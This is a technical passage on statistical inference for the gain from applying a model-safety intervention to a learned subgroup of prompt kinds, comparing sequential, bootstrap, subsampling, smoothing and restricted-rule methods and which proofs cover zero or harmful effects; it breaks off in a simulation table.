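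C3 allows the subgroup to keep changing, as long as the developer can estimate how much the scores vary for the current subgroup. This estimate could fail because the developer computes the standard deviation on the same prompts that produced the subgroup and the predicted rates. A learner flexible enough to memorise those prompts would predict their outcomes almost perfectly, and the estimated standard deviation would be too small for new prompts. Luedtke and van der Laan exclude this by limiting the set of functions that the learner can return. The average over the data must approach the true mean for every function in the set at once.

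### How much regret the interval tolerates

C5 is the condition that a developer cannot secure by design. Whether it holds depends on how many prompts have effects close to zero.

Regret arises only where the estimated effect has the wrong sign. If the true effect for some kind of prompt is +0.02 and the estimate is negative, the estimate is off by more than 0.02. An estimate whose largest error is e can therefore go wrong only on prompts whose effects lie within e of zero, and it loses at most e on each of them. Prompts with an effect of exactly zero cost nothing, so

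regret ≤ e × Pr{0 < |b(W)| ≤ e}.

The margin condition limits the probability on the right. It states that for some α > 0 and some constant C,

Pr{0 < |b(W)| ≤ t} ≤ C × t^α for every t > 0.

A larger α means fewer prompts have small non-zero effects. Setting t = e in the condition gives a regret of at most C × e^(1+α).

The largest error is a harsh measure of an estimate that is good for most prompts and poor for a few. Theorem 8 of the paper on the optimal value also bounds the regret by the root mean squared error of the estimated effects, r:

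regret ≤ C′ × r^(2(1+α)/(2+α)),

where C′ is another constant. To see where the exponent comes from, choose any cutoff t. Prompts with effects below t contribute at most t × C × t^α to the regret. For a prompt with an effect above t and an estimate of the wrong sign, the error is at least as large as the effect, and hence larger than t. The loss is then at most the squared error divided by t, which averages to at most r²/t. The two contributions are of the same size when t = r^(2/(2+α)), and this choice yields the exponent in the theorem.

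For the interval to be valid, the regret must shrink faster than 1/√n. Setting the two bounds against that target gives the rates at which the errors have to shrink:

| α | Exponent on r | r must shrink faster than | Or: largest error must shrink faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6/5 | n^(−5/12) | n^(−1/3) |
| 1 | 4/3 | n^(−3/8) | n^(−1/4) |
| 2 | 3/2 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/6) |

The easiest case is when prompts fall into a few kinds. There is then a smallest non-zero effect, and once the errors in the estimates are smaller than that effect, the regret is exactly zero. In the running example, the smallest non-zero effect is −0.08, for long documents. With 100 long-document prompts in each condition, the estimated effect has the wrong sign about 5% of the time. With 400 in each, this happens about once in 2,000 tests.

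If the covariates are continuous, as with an embedding, effects may take any value near zero. Luedtke and van der Laan consider α = 1 believable, because it holds whenever the density of the non-zero effects is bounded near zero. A larger α would require that density to fall to zero there. They are unsure how often this happens at exceptional laws, where a share of the population has an effect of exactly zero.

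Even when α = 1, the theorem requires the largest error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is hard to achieve with an embedding. If the effect is a twice-differentiable function of d covariates and has no simpler structure, standard results on regression put the best achievable largest error at about n^(−2/(4+d)), apart from a logarithmic factor. This is fast enough only with three or fewer covariates. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the theorem would apply only if the effect depended on them in a much simpler way, such as through a few topics.

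The number of times the developer relearns the subgroup also matters. Luedtke and van der Laan suggest relearning it only about ten times to save computation. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026), which extends the estimator to experiments that change the assignment probabilities as results come in, describes a problem with relearning only a fixed number of times. If the first chunk is a vanishing share of the data, such as √n prompts, a subgroup learned from very few prompts applies to a large share of the scores. With α = 1 and a first chunk of √n prompts, the root mean squared error would have to shrink faster than the −3/4 power of that chunk's size, while even the error of a simple average usually shrinks only at the −1/2 power. A first chunk of n/10 prompts avoids this problem because its size grows in proportion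 to n.

### An error in the proof, and what replaces it

Theorem 8 bounds the regret of one learned subgroup, but C5 concerns the average regret over all of them. Luedtke and van der Laan connected the two with Lemma 6 of the same paper. Applied to regrets, the lemma shows that if √j times the regret after j prompts goes to zero in probability, then so does √n times the average of the first n regrets. Going to zero in probability means that the chance of exceeding any fixed positive threshold goes to zero.

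In *Correction Note* (2021), Luedtke, Bibaut and van der Laan acknowledge that the lemma is false. The end of the proof treated two averages as having the same distribution, which is not true in general. They cite a counterexample from their 2020 paper *Sufficient and insufficient conditions for the stochastic convergence of Cesàro means*, which is about averages of the first n terms of a random sequence.

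An artificial learner shows what can go wrong. Suppose it relearns after every prompt and nearly always finds the right subgroup, role-play. After j prompts, though, it picks ciphers alone with probability 10/√j, independently of its other choices. This probability is 10% after 10,000 prompts and 1% after a million, so the regret goes to zero in probability at any chosen rate. But each mistake has a regret of 0.05, and the learner makes about 20√n mistakes in its first n choices. The average regret is therefore about 1/√n, which remains about two standard errors as the test grows. The two-sided interval misses the true gain about half the time, always because its upper limit is too low.

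The corrected lemma requires the regret multiplied by √j to go to zero almost surely. This means that for almost every infinite sequence of prompts, this product must eventually stay below any given threshold. The condition fails in the example because mistakes never stop recurring. In the corrected proof, every term is small after some point, so the average of the later terms is small too. The earlier terms have a fixed sum, which becomes negligible as n grows.

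The correction doesn't affect the theorem about the two-sided interval, because the theorem assumes C5, but it does affect the argument that C5 is reasonable to assume. To derive C5 from the margin condition, a developer now needs the errors of the estimated effects to shrink almost surely at the rates in the table above, and the ratio of true to estimated variance to approach 1 almost surely. The note also strengthens the limit on the learner's complexity, which must now hold almost surely.

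The subgroup paper has the same gap. To justify the sequential interval for the targeting gain, Luedtke and van der Laan cite a section of the earlier paper, and Lemma 6 in particular. They state that the sequential estimator needs the same conditions on the regret and on C4's remainder as the ordinary one-step estimator. But those conditions concern a single subgroup learned from all the data, and they are not enough for an average over many subgroups. The justification also needs one of the stronger conditions.

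Whitehouse and colleagues require the expected regret to shrink faster than 1/√n, rather than requiring almost-sure convergence. This excludes the learner in the example, whose expected regret after j prompts is 0.5/√j. They note that existing proofs that regret shrinks quickly in ordinary experiments gave only convergence in probability. They prove the stronger result for a particular learner that chooses from a restricted set of subgroups.

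A developer can also avoid the lemma by learning only a fixed number of subgroups, each from a fixed share of the data. With a first chunk of n/10 prompts and nine more of the same size, R is a sum of nine terms, however large n becomes. If each of the nine regrets is small compared with 1/√n in probability, so is their sum. The lemma fails only when the number of learned subgroups grows with n, which gives rare mistakes more chances to occur. Using ten chunks increases the width by about 5%, because the first tenth of the prompts supplies no scores.

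### A lower limit that survives a bad subgroup

A developer who cannot justify C5 can still use the lower limit of the 95% interval. Theorem 4 of the paper on the optimal value requires only C1 to C4, and it guarantees that this limit lies below the true value with a probability of at least 97.5% in large samples. If C5 also holds, the probability approaches 97.5%.

The error splits into M and the regret, R. No learned subgroup can beat the best one, so every term in R is zero or positive. Regret can therefore only lower the estimate, and an estimate that is too low does not invalidate the lower limit. The correction of Lemma 6 does little harm here, because the proof does not use C5 and C4 holds automatically in a coin-toss test.

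Suppose a learner is too crude to separate role-play from long documents, although the covariates would allow it, and always puts both in the subgroup. The true gain of that subgroup is 3 points, while the targeting gain is 5 points. With 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 supply scores, the margin is 1.2 points, so a typical interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2 points. The lower limit is a valid lower bound on the gain of the best subgroup, but it is more cautious than necessary. The upper limit is wrong because it is below 5 points, and with more prompts it would fall further below.

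The lower limit is often the one that matters for deciding whether to deploy an intervention. Luedtke and van der Laan imagine policymakers who will adopt targeted treatment if its value exceeds some threshold. A developer can reason in the same way, and can reject the hypothesis that the intervention helps on no kind of prompt if the lower limit is above zero. The upper limit matters for deciding whether to abandon the intervention, and a developer who relies on a poor learner may give up something useful. Luedtke and van der Laan suggest raising the upper limit to the ordinary full-data estimate whenever that estimate is higher, since the ordinary estimate tends to overstate the gain, but they offer no proof for this.

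The method can also handle a very wide search. Their general paper applies it to the largest correlation between an outcome and any of p predictors. The lower limit stays valid as p grows, as long as log p grows more slowly than √n, and it falls short of the true maximum by little more than the order of √(log p / n). On that scale, searching 100,000 predictors instead of 100 makes the shortfall only about 1.6 times as large. The result concerns correlations, so a developer who wanted the same guarantee for a search over thousands of prompt tags would need a separate proof.

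Under C1 to C4, the interval covers a weighted average of the true gains of the successive subgroups. The developer would normally ship the subgroup learned from all the data, and this guarantee does not yet apply to that subgroup alone. Theorem 5 of the paper on the optimal value extends it to the final subgroup if the gains of the successive subgroups approach a limit quickly enough, even if that limit is not the best possible gain. The crude learner above meets this condition because its gain is 0.03 every time, so both ends of its interval are valid for its final subgroup. A learner that keeps switching between subgroups with different gains does not meet it.

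### When no prompt benefits

All the results so far require the scores to keep varying, a condition that Luedtke and van der Laan call (V+′) in their subgroup paper. It states that for some δ > 0, with probability approaching 1, the true standard deviation of the scores exceeds δ for every learned subgroup. Like (V+), it fails if the intervention harms every kind of prompt, because the learned subgroup is soon empty and every score is then zero, which leaves the weight 1/σ̂ⱼ undefined. The same may happen if the intervention has no effect on any prompt.

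Luedtke and van der Laan respond by placing a floor under the estimated standard deviations. The developer chooses a fixed δ > 0 in advance and replaces any smaller σ̂ⱼ with δ, both in the weights and in the width of the interval. Luedtke and van der Laan mistakenly call the resulting interval "no wider" than the original. It is no narrower, because the harmonic mean is at least as large with the floor as without it, according to the inequality in the same sentence of their paper.

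They conjecture that the interval with the floor is conservative whenever the floor is active, meaning that it covers the true gain at least 95% of the time in large samples. They say they tried to prove this and found it difficult. They do give an argument for a version with added noise. Wherever σ̂ⱼ is below δ, the developer adds to the score a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance δ² − σ̂ⱼ². The noisy score has a standard deviation of about δ, so dividing by δ gives each term a variance of about 1, and the martingale theorem applies again. The coverage of the interval around the noisy estimate then approaches 95% without (V+′), provided that the regret is small enough and the other conditions hold.

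Luedtke and van der Laan expect the noise to be unnecessary, and the case of harm everywhere shows why. If every learned subgroup is empty, the estimate without noise is exactly zero, which is correct, and its interval always contains zero. With noise added, the estimate is only noise, and its interval misses zero 5% of the time. Adding noise would also give two analysts different intervals from the same data. Luedtke and van der Laan therefore recommend the version without noise in practice, and offer the noisy one to readers who prioritize theoretical soundness.

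Removing noise from a martingale can reduce coverage, contrary to their intuition, because noise can carry an estimate that lies just outside the permitted range back into it. Suppose the terms stopped varying when their standardised total first passed 1.96 in either direction. The total would then end at or beyond 1.96 in either direction about 10% of the time, even though its variance never exceeded that of a standard normal variable. A proof of the conjecture must therefore use something specific about how learned subgroups depend on the data.

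There is some reason for optimism about the lower limit. When the intervention does badly in a chunk by chance, those results enter the learning data and tend to push the affected kinds of prompt out of the subgroup. Later scores then become zero, and the total tends to freeze at a low value. A low total can put the whole interval below zero, but the targeting gain is never negative, so the developer can raise a negative upper limit to zero. The harmful error would be a lower limit above zero, and freezing at low values makes that less likely. This argument is heuristic, and the paper leaves the conjecture open.

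The choice of δ matters most when the benefiting prompts are rare. With δ = 0.1 and 1,800 scored prompts, the margin is at least 0.46 points. This floor would have no effect in the running example, because the scores have a standard deviation of 0.46 or more whenever role-play is in the subgroup. But if role-play made up one prompt in a thousand, the standard deviation would be only 0.03, and the floor would make the interval about 3.5 times as wide when the true gain is 0.02 points. A much smaller δ would not widen that interval, but it would also allow a nearly empty subgroup to produce a very narrow one.

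Luedtke and van der Laan mention another solution, changing the quantity being estimated. If the subgroup must contain at least 10% of the population, it can never become empty, and the scores normally keep varying. The developer would then estimate the gain from the best subgroup of at least that size. This gain is negative if the intervention harms every kind of prompt. If the intervention helps only against a rare attack, the gain includes the effect on many prompts that do not benefit.

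## Proofs for other methods, and which of them cover a zero effect

The sequential estimator needs an assumption about regret for its upper limit, and only a conjecture supports the estimator when no prompt benefits. Several other methods avoid one or both of these weaknesses, but they give a wider interval or estimate a different quantity. Their proofs differ in what they cover when the effect is zero for some kinds of prompt, when it is zero for all kinds, and when the intervention harms every kind. They also differ in how much they guarantee about a test of a given size.

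### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

A pointwise guarantee means that, for a fixed population, coverage approaches 95% as the number of prompts grows, but the sample size needed to get close may differ between populations. A uniform guarantee means that a single sample size is large enough for every population in a stated class.

The ordinary bootstrap interval is valid pointwise but not uniformly. With one kind of prompt and any fixed effect, its coverage approaches 95% or more as the test grows. But at every sample size, its coverage is only about 67% when the effect equals one standard error. A developer who has run one test cannot tell which situation applies.

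The margin condition can hide the same problem. With α = 1, it requires the share of prompts with non-zero effects of size t or less to be at most C × t. If a quarter of the prompts have an effect of 0.01, C must be at least 25, and if their effect is 0.001, C must be at least 250. Any fixed population with a few kinds of prompt satisfies the condition for some C, but no single C works for all such populations, so a theorem that relies on the condition cannot be uniform over all of them.

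### Splitting the data once

The simplest valid method learns a subgroup on half of the prompts and estimates its gain on the other half. The usual confidence interval then covers the learned subgroup's gain, even if the best subgroup is not unique. However, its margin in the test of 2,000 prompts is 2.8 points instead of 2.0.

If the intervention does nothing, every subgroup has a gain of zero, so there is no regret and the method's interval contains zero 95% of the time. If the intervention harms every kind of prompt, the learned subgroup is soon empty and the estimate is correctly zero. But the normal approximation needs a reasonable number of scored prompts in the subgroup. If the learned subgroup makes up one prompt in a thousand, a second half with 1,000 prompts will contain about one of them.

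The interval also covers the targeting gain if the regret is small compared with 1/√n. Pointwise and uniform guarantees differ on this condition. Suppose there are 25 equally common kinds of prompt, and the true effect for each is three quarters of the standard error of its estimate from half the data. The learner wrongly leaves out each kind about 23% of the time. The resulting regret is about one standard error of the estimated gain, and the interval covers the targeting gain in roughly 82% of datasets. The extra misses all occur because the upper limit is too low, so the lower limit remains valid.

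Whitehouse and colleagues consider learning from only n/log n of the prompts, about 1,090 out of 10,000, and keeping the rest for scoring. Because that share shrinks as n grows, the regret would have to fall faster than their general result guarantees. They think such rates may be possible under a margin condition, but the existing proof they cite also implies a unique best rule. Learning from a fixed share, such as half, avoids this difficulty.

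### Resampling fewer prompts

The ordinary bootstrap fails near the kink because the original noise, Z, is as large as the noise that resampling adds. The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only m prompts each time, where m grows with n but becomes a negligible share of it. For one kind of prompt with a true effect of h/√n, the recomputed gain minus the original estimate, multiplied by √m, is

max(√(m/n) × (h + Z) + Z*, 0) − √(m/n) × max(h + Z, 0).

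As m/n shrinks, the contribution of Z vanishes and the expression approaches max(Z*, 0), which has the same distribution as the true error when h is zero. If the effect is a fixed positive number, h grows in proportion to √n, the maxima no longer change the result, and the expression approaches Z*, which also has the correct distribution. The argument extends to any fixed number of kinds. The method is therefore valid pointwise in all three populations.

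The method is not uniformly valid, because it treats every effect of order 1/√n as zero. For example, a developer might have 10,000 prompts, m = 100 and a true effect of one standard error. If the developer rescales the differences to the full sample size and subtracts their percentiles from the estimate, the upper limit is only 1.1 times the estimated gain. The interval then covers the true gain about 51% of the time, less often than the ordinary bootstrap interval does.

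*Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Bibhas Chakraborty and co-authors that assumes a linear model for the outcomes, and reports that its intervals shrink with m rather than with n. With 10,000 prompts and m = 1,000, an interval would be about 3.2 times as wide as one that shrinks with n. Small tests also limit the choice of m. With 800 prompts in 25 kinds, a resample of 100 has on average two prompts of each kind in each condition.

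### Averaging over many small subsamples

Luedtke and van der Laan left open whether a developer could average the sequential estimate over many orderings of the prompts. In *Breaking the Curse of Nonregularity with Subagging* (2020), Chengchun Shi, Wenbin Lu and Rui Song found a related average that works for estimating the optimal value. As Li and Brunskill describe the method, it learns a rule on a random subsample, evaluates it on the remaining data, repeats this many times and combines the results.

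The size of the subsamples is what matters. Suppose all n prompts together put the estimated effect for ciphers z standard errors from zero. Among subsamples of s prompts, the share that place ciphers in the subgroup is about

Φ(z/√(n/s − 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the true effect is zero, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of datasets. If each subsample is half the data, the share can then be anything from 2.5% to 97.5%, so averaging has not removed the element of chance. If each subsample is a tenth of the data, the share lies between 26% and 74%, and at a hundredth it lies between 42% and 58%. As s/n shrinks, the share approaches one half in every dataset. The average then has a fixed limit, in which ciphers count at half weight, and the usual normal approximation works again.

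In the running example with 2,000 prompts, giving ciphers and direct requests half weight results in a margin for the gain of about 2.3 points. The margin is 2.0 points for role-play alone and 3.1 points when the subgroup contains all three kinds of prompts.

But rules learned from small subsamples are worse. A subsample of 200 prompts has about 25 long-document prompts in each condition, and a rule learned from it gets the sign of their effect wrong about 21% of the time and leaves out role-play about 6% of the time. Together these mistakes lower the estimate by about 0.7 points. The proof requires this loss to become negligible, and Whitehouse and colleagues count Shi, Lu and Song's method among those that assume a margin condition. The developer must also train more models as the test grows, which takes a lot of compute if each one is a neural network.

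### Smoothing the kink

Whitehouse and colleagues, in the smoothing paper, keep the number of models constant by changing the function with the kink. They replace the maximum of the two mean outcomes with a softmax, a weighted average that gives more weight to the larger one. With two conditions, the gain for a kind of prompt with effect b changes from max(b, 0) to

b/(1 + e^(−βb)).

The smoothed gain is the gain from applying the intervention with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βb)). A larger smoothing parameter β makes this probability rise more sharply from 0 to 1 as b passes zero. The smoothed gain is smaller than the true gain by |b|/(1 + e^(β|b|)), which is at most about 0.28/β.

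The proof depends on the softmax shortfall being exactly zero at b = 0. Earlier work often used the softplus instead, which exceeds the maximum by (log 2)/β when two outcomes tie. With β = 50, that would add 1.4 points of false gain for every kind of prompt with no effect. With softmax, only small non-zero effects cause bias. Under a slightly stronger form of the margin condition, prompts with effects of order 1/β make up a share of order β^(−α). Each contributes an error of order 1/β, so the total bias is of order β^(−(1+α)).

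For this bias to be negligible compared with 1/√n, β must grow faster than n^(1/(2(1+α))). But a larger β makes the curve bend more sharply near zero, so errors in the predicted outcomes cause larger errors in the estimated gain. If the true effect for some kind of prompt is zero and its estimate is off by e, the estimated gain for that kind is off by about βe²/4. The theorem therefore requires the root mean squared error of the predictions to shrink faster than β^(−1/2) × n^(−1/4). When α = 1, β must grow faster than n^(1/4), so the prediction error must shrink slightly faster than n^(−3/8), the rate that the sequential estimator needs. Smoothing thus saves computation but does not make learning from an embedding easier. However, it requires only convergence in probability, so the false lemma about averages does not affect it.

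These rates don't determine β for a given sample, so the developer still has to choose a number. With 10,000 prompts, n^(1/4) is 10. In the running example, β = 10 gives a smoothed gain of 3.8 points instead of 5, because role-play gets the intervention only 88% of the time and long documents get it 31% of the time. With β = 50, the smoothed gain is 4.96 points, but at this β an error of 0.02 in the estimated effect for ciphers, which is typical at this sample size, changes the result by about 0.1 points.

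Li and Brunskill object that smoothing and subsampling both reduce the effective sample size below n, and say they know of no such method that keeps the smallest possible variance when targeting has a real benefit. However, the theorem in the smoothing paper shows that its estimator of the optimal value has the smallest possible variance whenever the best choice is unique for almost everyone.

### From the optimal value to the targeting gain

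Subsample averaging and softmax smoothing both estimate the optimal value. To get the targeting gain, a developer must subtract the baseline mean, and that subtraction can remove all the variance.

With softmax smoothing, the subtraction is safe if the effect is zero everywhere. Every kind of prompt then gets the intervention with a probability close to one half, so the estimated gain is close to half the estimated average effect, which is approximately normal and centred on zero. In a test of 800 prompts in four kinds, with 80% of answers safe in both conditions, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points and the interval would contain zero at about the usual rate. The ordinary method gave an average false gain of 2.3 points in the same test.

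The interval can miss the true value when the intervention does harm on every kind of prompt. Suppose the intervention lowers the safe rate from 80% to 72% on every kind of prompt, and the developer has 10,000 prompts and uses β = 50. The smoothed gain is −0.14 points with a margin of about 0.09, so the interval excludes the true value of zero. As with the ordinary estimator, nothing controls the ratio of the error to the standard error. Raising the negative upper limit to zero makes the interval include the true value in this example, but the theorem for the optimal value does not guarantee that this always works.

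A cruder method works in all three populations. The developer computes a 97.5% interval for the optimal value and another for the baseline mean, then subtracts each end of one interval from the opposite end of the other. The resulting interval covers the targeting gain at least 95% of the time in large samples. In the running example with 2,000 prompts, however, its margin is about 5.7 points, which is nearly three times the usual 2.0 and larger than the gain.

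### Choosing from a restricted set of rules

All the methods that rely on a margin condition allow any subgroup. The condition isn't needed if the developer restricts the search to a limited set of rules. In their paper on adaptive experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues choose the rule with the highest estimated gain on past prompts, score it on the next prompts, and weight the scores as the sequential estimator does. They prove that the resulting interval is valid without a margin condition, even when several rules tie for best. They say no earlier method gave a generally valid normal interval for restricted rules with ties, even in an ordinary randomised test.

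The restriction is a limit on the VC dimension of the sets of prompts on which two rules can disagree. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of prompts from which these sets can pick out every possible subset. If there are K kinds of prompt and the rules can select any subgroup of kinds, the VC dimension is K. It is also finite for rules that apply the intervention when a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates exceeds a threshold. The target is the gain from the best allowed rule, which is smaller than the targeting gain if no allowed rule selects the best subgroup.

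The central step is a proof that the expected regret shrinks faster than 1/√n when the effects stay fixed as n grows. This is compatible with the established result that, in the worst case, no learner's expected regret can shrink faster than the order of 1/√n, because the worst-case effect can change with n. With one kind of prompt and a fixed effect, the chance of getting the sign wrong soon becomes negligible. But at every sample size, an effect of three quarters of a standard error produces a regret of about 0.17 standard errors. The new guarantee is therefore pointwise rather than uniform, and the example with 25 kinds of prompt and 82% coverage does not contradict it.

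The theorem also allows the assignment probabilities to change as results come in, so a developer could send more prompts to whichever condition seems to be working better. The smaller of the two probabilities may fall in proportion to t^(−γ) after t prompts, for any γ below 1, but the interval after n prompts then narrows only in proportion to n^(−(1−γ)/2). If γ is 1/2, a hundred times as many prompts makes the interval about three times narrower instead of ten times. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that become fully deterministic unless the developer gives each condition a minimum probability.

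The method has practical drawbacks even in a coin-toss test. Finding the exact best rule can require a slow search, and faster approximations may not find it. The developer can reduce the work by relearning the rule only each time the data double. The scores also don't use predicted outcomes, and leaving these out raises the margin from 2.1 to 3.9 points in the test of 2,000 prompts. Whitehouse and colleagues say that their results extend naturally to scores with predictions if the prediction models are not too complex.

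### Leaving out the rule that treats no one

The proof requires the scores to keep varying for every rule in the set. Two assumptions ensure this when the developer measures gains against applying the intervention to no prompt. One is that outcomes vary for every kind of prompt, both with and without the intervention. This assumption fails if the model always gives safe answers to some kind of prompt. The authors think their assumptions on outcomes could probably be weaker.

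The other is that every rule in the set applies the intervention to at least a fixed share of prompts, so the set excludes the rule that applies it to none. Whitehouse and colleagues note that this rule could be included if the best rule's gain were above zero, but they reject this option because a developer cannot verify that condition. Assuming a gain above zero would also rule out the case in which the intervention helps on no prompt.

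The theorem still covers the case where the effect is zero everywhere, even with that rule excluded. Every remaining rule then has a gain of exactly zero, so the best of them does too, and the interval covers zero. If the intervention harms every kind of prompt, the best remaining rule has a negative gain. For example, if the least harmful choice is to apply the intervention to a quarter of the prompts, where its effect is −0.02, the interval covers −0.5 points instead of the true targeting gain of zero.

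Raising any negative interval limit to zero fixes this when prompts fall into a fixed number of kinds and the set contains every non-empty subgroup of kinds. The targeting gain is then the larger of zero and the best remaining gain, so the adjusted interval contains the targeting gain whenever the original contains the best remaining gain. The adjusted interval is therefore valid pointwise in all three populations, provided that outcomes vary. Its validity doesn't depend on a fixed lower bound on the standard deviations or on the conjecture that Luedtke and van der Laan could not prove.

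The adjustment works less well with an embedding, because the developer must choose a minimum share of prompts, say 10%, and the benefiting subgroup may be smaller. The lower limit is still valid, but the upper limit may be too low.

A developer can also change the baseline to one that applies the intervention to a random half of prompts. Every fixed rule differs from this baseline, so no rule has to be left out. But the gain in the running example would then be 0.05 − 0.015 = 0.035, which measures improvement over random use rather than over the original baseline.

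### Allowing for every rule at once

An analyst can use all the data to estimate the gain of every rule and then correct for having searched for the best one, instead of learning a rule on some prompts and scoring it on others. If several rules tie for best, the largest estimate behaves like the maximum of several correlated normal variables. Whitehouse and colleagues cite econometrics papers that use special bootstraps to approximate such maxima, including Kirill Ponomarev and Vira Semenova's *On the lower confidence band for the optimal welfare* (2024).

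One way to obtain a uniform guarantee is to find a number c such that, with 95% probability, every rule's estimate is within c standard errors of its true gain. The interval then runs from the largest value of (estimate − c standard errors) to the largest value of (estimate + c standard errors). Whenever all the estimates are that accurate, the interval contains the best gain, whichever rule attains it. The proof does not use regret, a margin condition or a unique best rule. The rule that treats no prompts can stay in the set because its gain is known to be zero. The interval is uniformly valid in all three populations if the number of kinds of prompt is fixed, there are enough prompts of each kind, and outcomes vary.

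The drawback is that the interval is wide. Four kinds of prompt allow 15 non-empty subgroups, and a simple correction for multiple comparisons sets c at 2.94 instead of 1.96. If the estimates in the running example equaled the true effects, the interval with 2,000 prompts would run from 2.0 to 9.7 points, compared with 3.0 to 7.0 for role-play alone. With 25 kinds there are more than 33 million subgroups, and the simple correction sets c at about 6. Many of those subgroups overlap, which makes their estimates correlated, so a bootstrap that accounts for the correlations can use a smaller c.

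The lower limit can come from a subgroup other than the best one. Suppose the true effect for ciphers were +0.01 instead of zero. Adding ciphers to role-play would raise the gain from 5 to 5.25 points, but outcomes on ciphers vary so much that an ordinary lower limit would typically fall from 3.0 to 2.3 points. A developer who wants the strongest valid claim about the minimum gain may therefore do better with a subgroup that is slightly too small.

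### Testing categories fixed in advance

The problem is much easier if the developer fixes a few kinds of prompt before seeing any outcomes and only wants a yes-or-no answer. In medicine, Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon's 1985 test checks whether a treatment helps some groups of patients and harms others, which is called a qualitative interaction. Li and Brunskill describe it as a likelihood-ratio test for a small set of subgroups chosen beforehand.

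The test divides each group's estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. It then sums the squares separately for positive and negative estimates. It detects an interaction if the smaller sum exceeds a critical value, which is 5.43 for four groups at the 5% level. In the running example with 2,000 prompts, typical results would be 25 for role-play and 6.7 for long documents. Since 6.7 exceeds 5.43, the developer would conclude that the intervention helps on some kinds of prompts and does harm on others.

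A similar test checks whether the intervention helps on any kind of prompt. Its null hypothesis is that every effect is zero or negative. The developer compares the sum for the positive estimates alone with a critical value, which is 6.50 for four kinds of prompt. A false alarm is most likely when every effect is exactly zero, and the critical value allows for that case. Both tests are uniformly valid in large samples, including when effects are zero or the intervention does harm. Neither gives an interval for the size of the gain, and both lose their guarantee if the developer chooses the kinds of prompt after looking at the results.

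### Comparing with the best single intervention

Li and Brunskill's K-fold Personalization Test also checks whether different people need different treatments, but it can handle many covariates and more than two treatments. It measures the gain over the best single treatment (2 points in the running example) instead of the targeting gain (5 points).

The test divides the data into K folds. The analyst uses some folds to learn a rule and the best single treatment, others to model the outcomes and the assignment probabilities, and one to score the difference between the rule and that treatment. The folds rotate until each has been used for scoring once. The analyst repeats this procedure over many random divisions and averages the results, so that the conclusion depends less on any one division. Li and Brunskill use six folds in their main experiments, three of them to learn the rule.

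They state a theorem that the false positive rate tends to zero as the data grow, rather than to the usual 2.5% for a one-sided test with a critical value of 1.96. They reason that when targeting adds nothing, the learned rule increasingly gives everyone the best single treatment. The two options the test compares then become identical, so their difference is exactly zero.

However, the proof has a gap. It drops one part of the estimated difference after showing that it is negligible, but then divides the rest by a standard error that may also shrink to zero. The conclusion still holds if prompts fall into a few kinds, because the learned rule eventually matches the best single treatment exactly, but it can fail with continuous covariates. For example, the effect might rise steadily from zero along some covariate while the learner wrongly leaves out a share n^(−0.4) of prompts, those with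 the smallest effects. All the stated assumptions can then hold, yet the false-positive rate approaches 2.5% instead of zero. That rate is still acceptable, so the example weakens the theorem but doesn't make the test unsafe.

The assumptions matter more for a developer who fears that the intervention does nothing. The best single treatment must be unique, and the test must identify it quickly. When the only options are to apply the intervention or not, this excludes an average effect of zero, and therefore a zero effect everywhere. It also excludes an intervention that helps half of the prompts and harms the other half equally, although targeting would be very useful there. A further assumption requires a unique best choice for almost every prompt, which rules out a zero effect on any sizeable share of them. The assumptions allow an intervention that does harm on every prompt, since the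 best choice is then never to apply it.

Li and Brunskill acknowledge these limits. For the case of no effect anywhere, they have a simulation and one real dataset but no proof. They suggest first testing whether effects vary, because targeting can beat the best single treatment only if they do. This test protects against falsely claiming a gain over the best single treatment, but it does not help with the targeting gain over no intervention. An intervention that raised the safe rate by 5 points on every kind of prompt would show no variation and still have a targeting gain of 5 points. To prove that their estimator is approximately normal with the smallest possible variance, they also assume that the rule's regret shrinks faster than 1/√n.

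### What each proof covers

The table covers coin-toss tests with independent prompts. "Few kinds" means a fixed number of kinds of prompt, each with a fixed share of the population and varying outcomes. "Yes" means that the guarantee holds for the quantity in the second column.

| Method | Quantity | Zero effect in some strata | Zero effect everywhere | Harm everywhere | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
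| Single split, few kinds | Learned subgroup's gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uniform |
| Single split, few kinds | Targeting gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pointwise; uniform for the lower limit |
| Sequential one-step estimator with a floor | Targeting gain | Yes, if regret is small | Conjecture | Conjecture | Pointwise |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap, few kinds | Targeting gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pointwise |
| Averaging over small subsamples | Optimal value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pointwise, with a margin condition |
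| Softmax smoothing | Optimal value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pointwise, with a margin condition |
| Softmax smoothing minus the baseline mean | Targeting gain | Yes, if some prompts benefit | Yes | No | Pointwise, with a margin condition |
| Restricted rules, few kinds, negative limits raised to zero | Targeting gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pointwise |
| Allowance for every rule at once, few kinds | Targeting gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uniform |
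| Test of categories fixed in advance | Whether any kind benefits (no interval) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uniform |
| K-fold Personalization Test | Gain over the best single intervention | No | No | Yes | Pointwise |

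## Simulations with a known answer

The guarantees in the last table hold for large samples, but most of the proofs don't specify how large. In a simulation, statisticians specify the population, so they know its true targeting gain. They then draw many datasets from it and measure coverage directly. If coverage stays low on even one population, the method is not generally valid. Good coverage on a few populations is weaker evidence, because coverage may be worse on others.

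The measured coverage has a margin of error too. If the true coverage is 95%, a simulation with 2,000 datasets measures it to within about 1 percentage point, and one with 250 datasets to within about 3.

### Six populations, three of them without a gain

In the subgroup paper, Luedtke and van der Laan gave each simulated person four independent covariates, W₁ to W₄, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They assigned the intervention by a fair coin flip, and the outcome was 0 or 1. Nobody benefits in the three populations whose names begin with N, so the true gain there is zero.

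| Population | What the intervention does | Zero effect | Harmed | Targeting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| N2 | Harms people with high W₁, slightly at first and then more | 80% | 20% | 0 |
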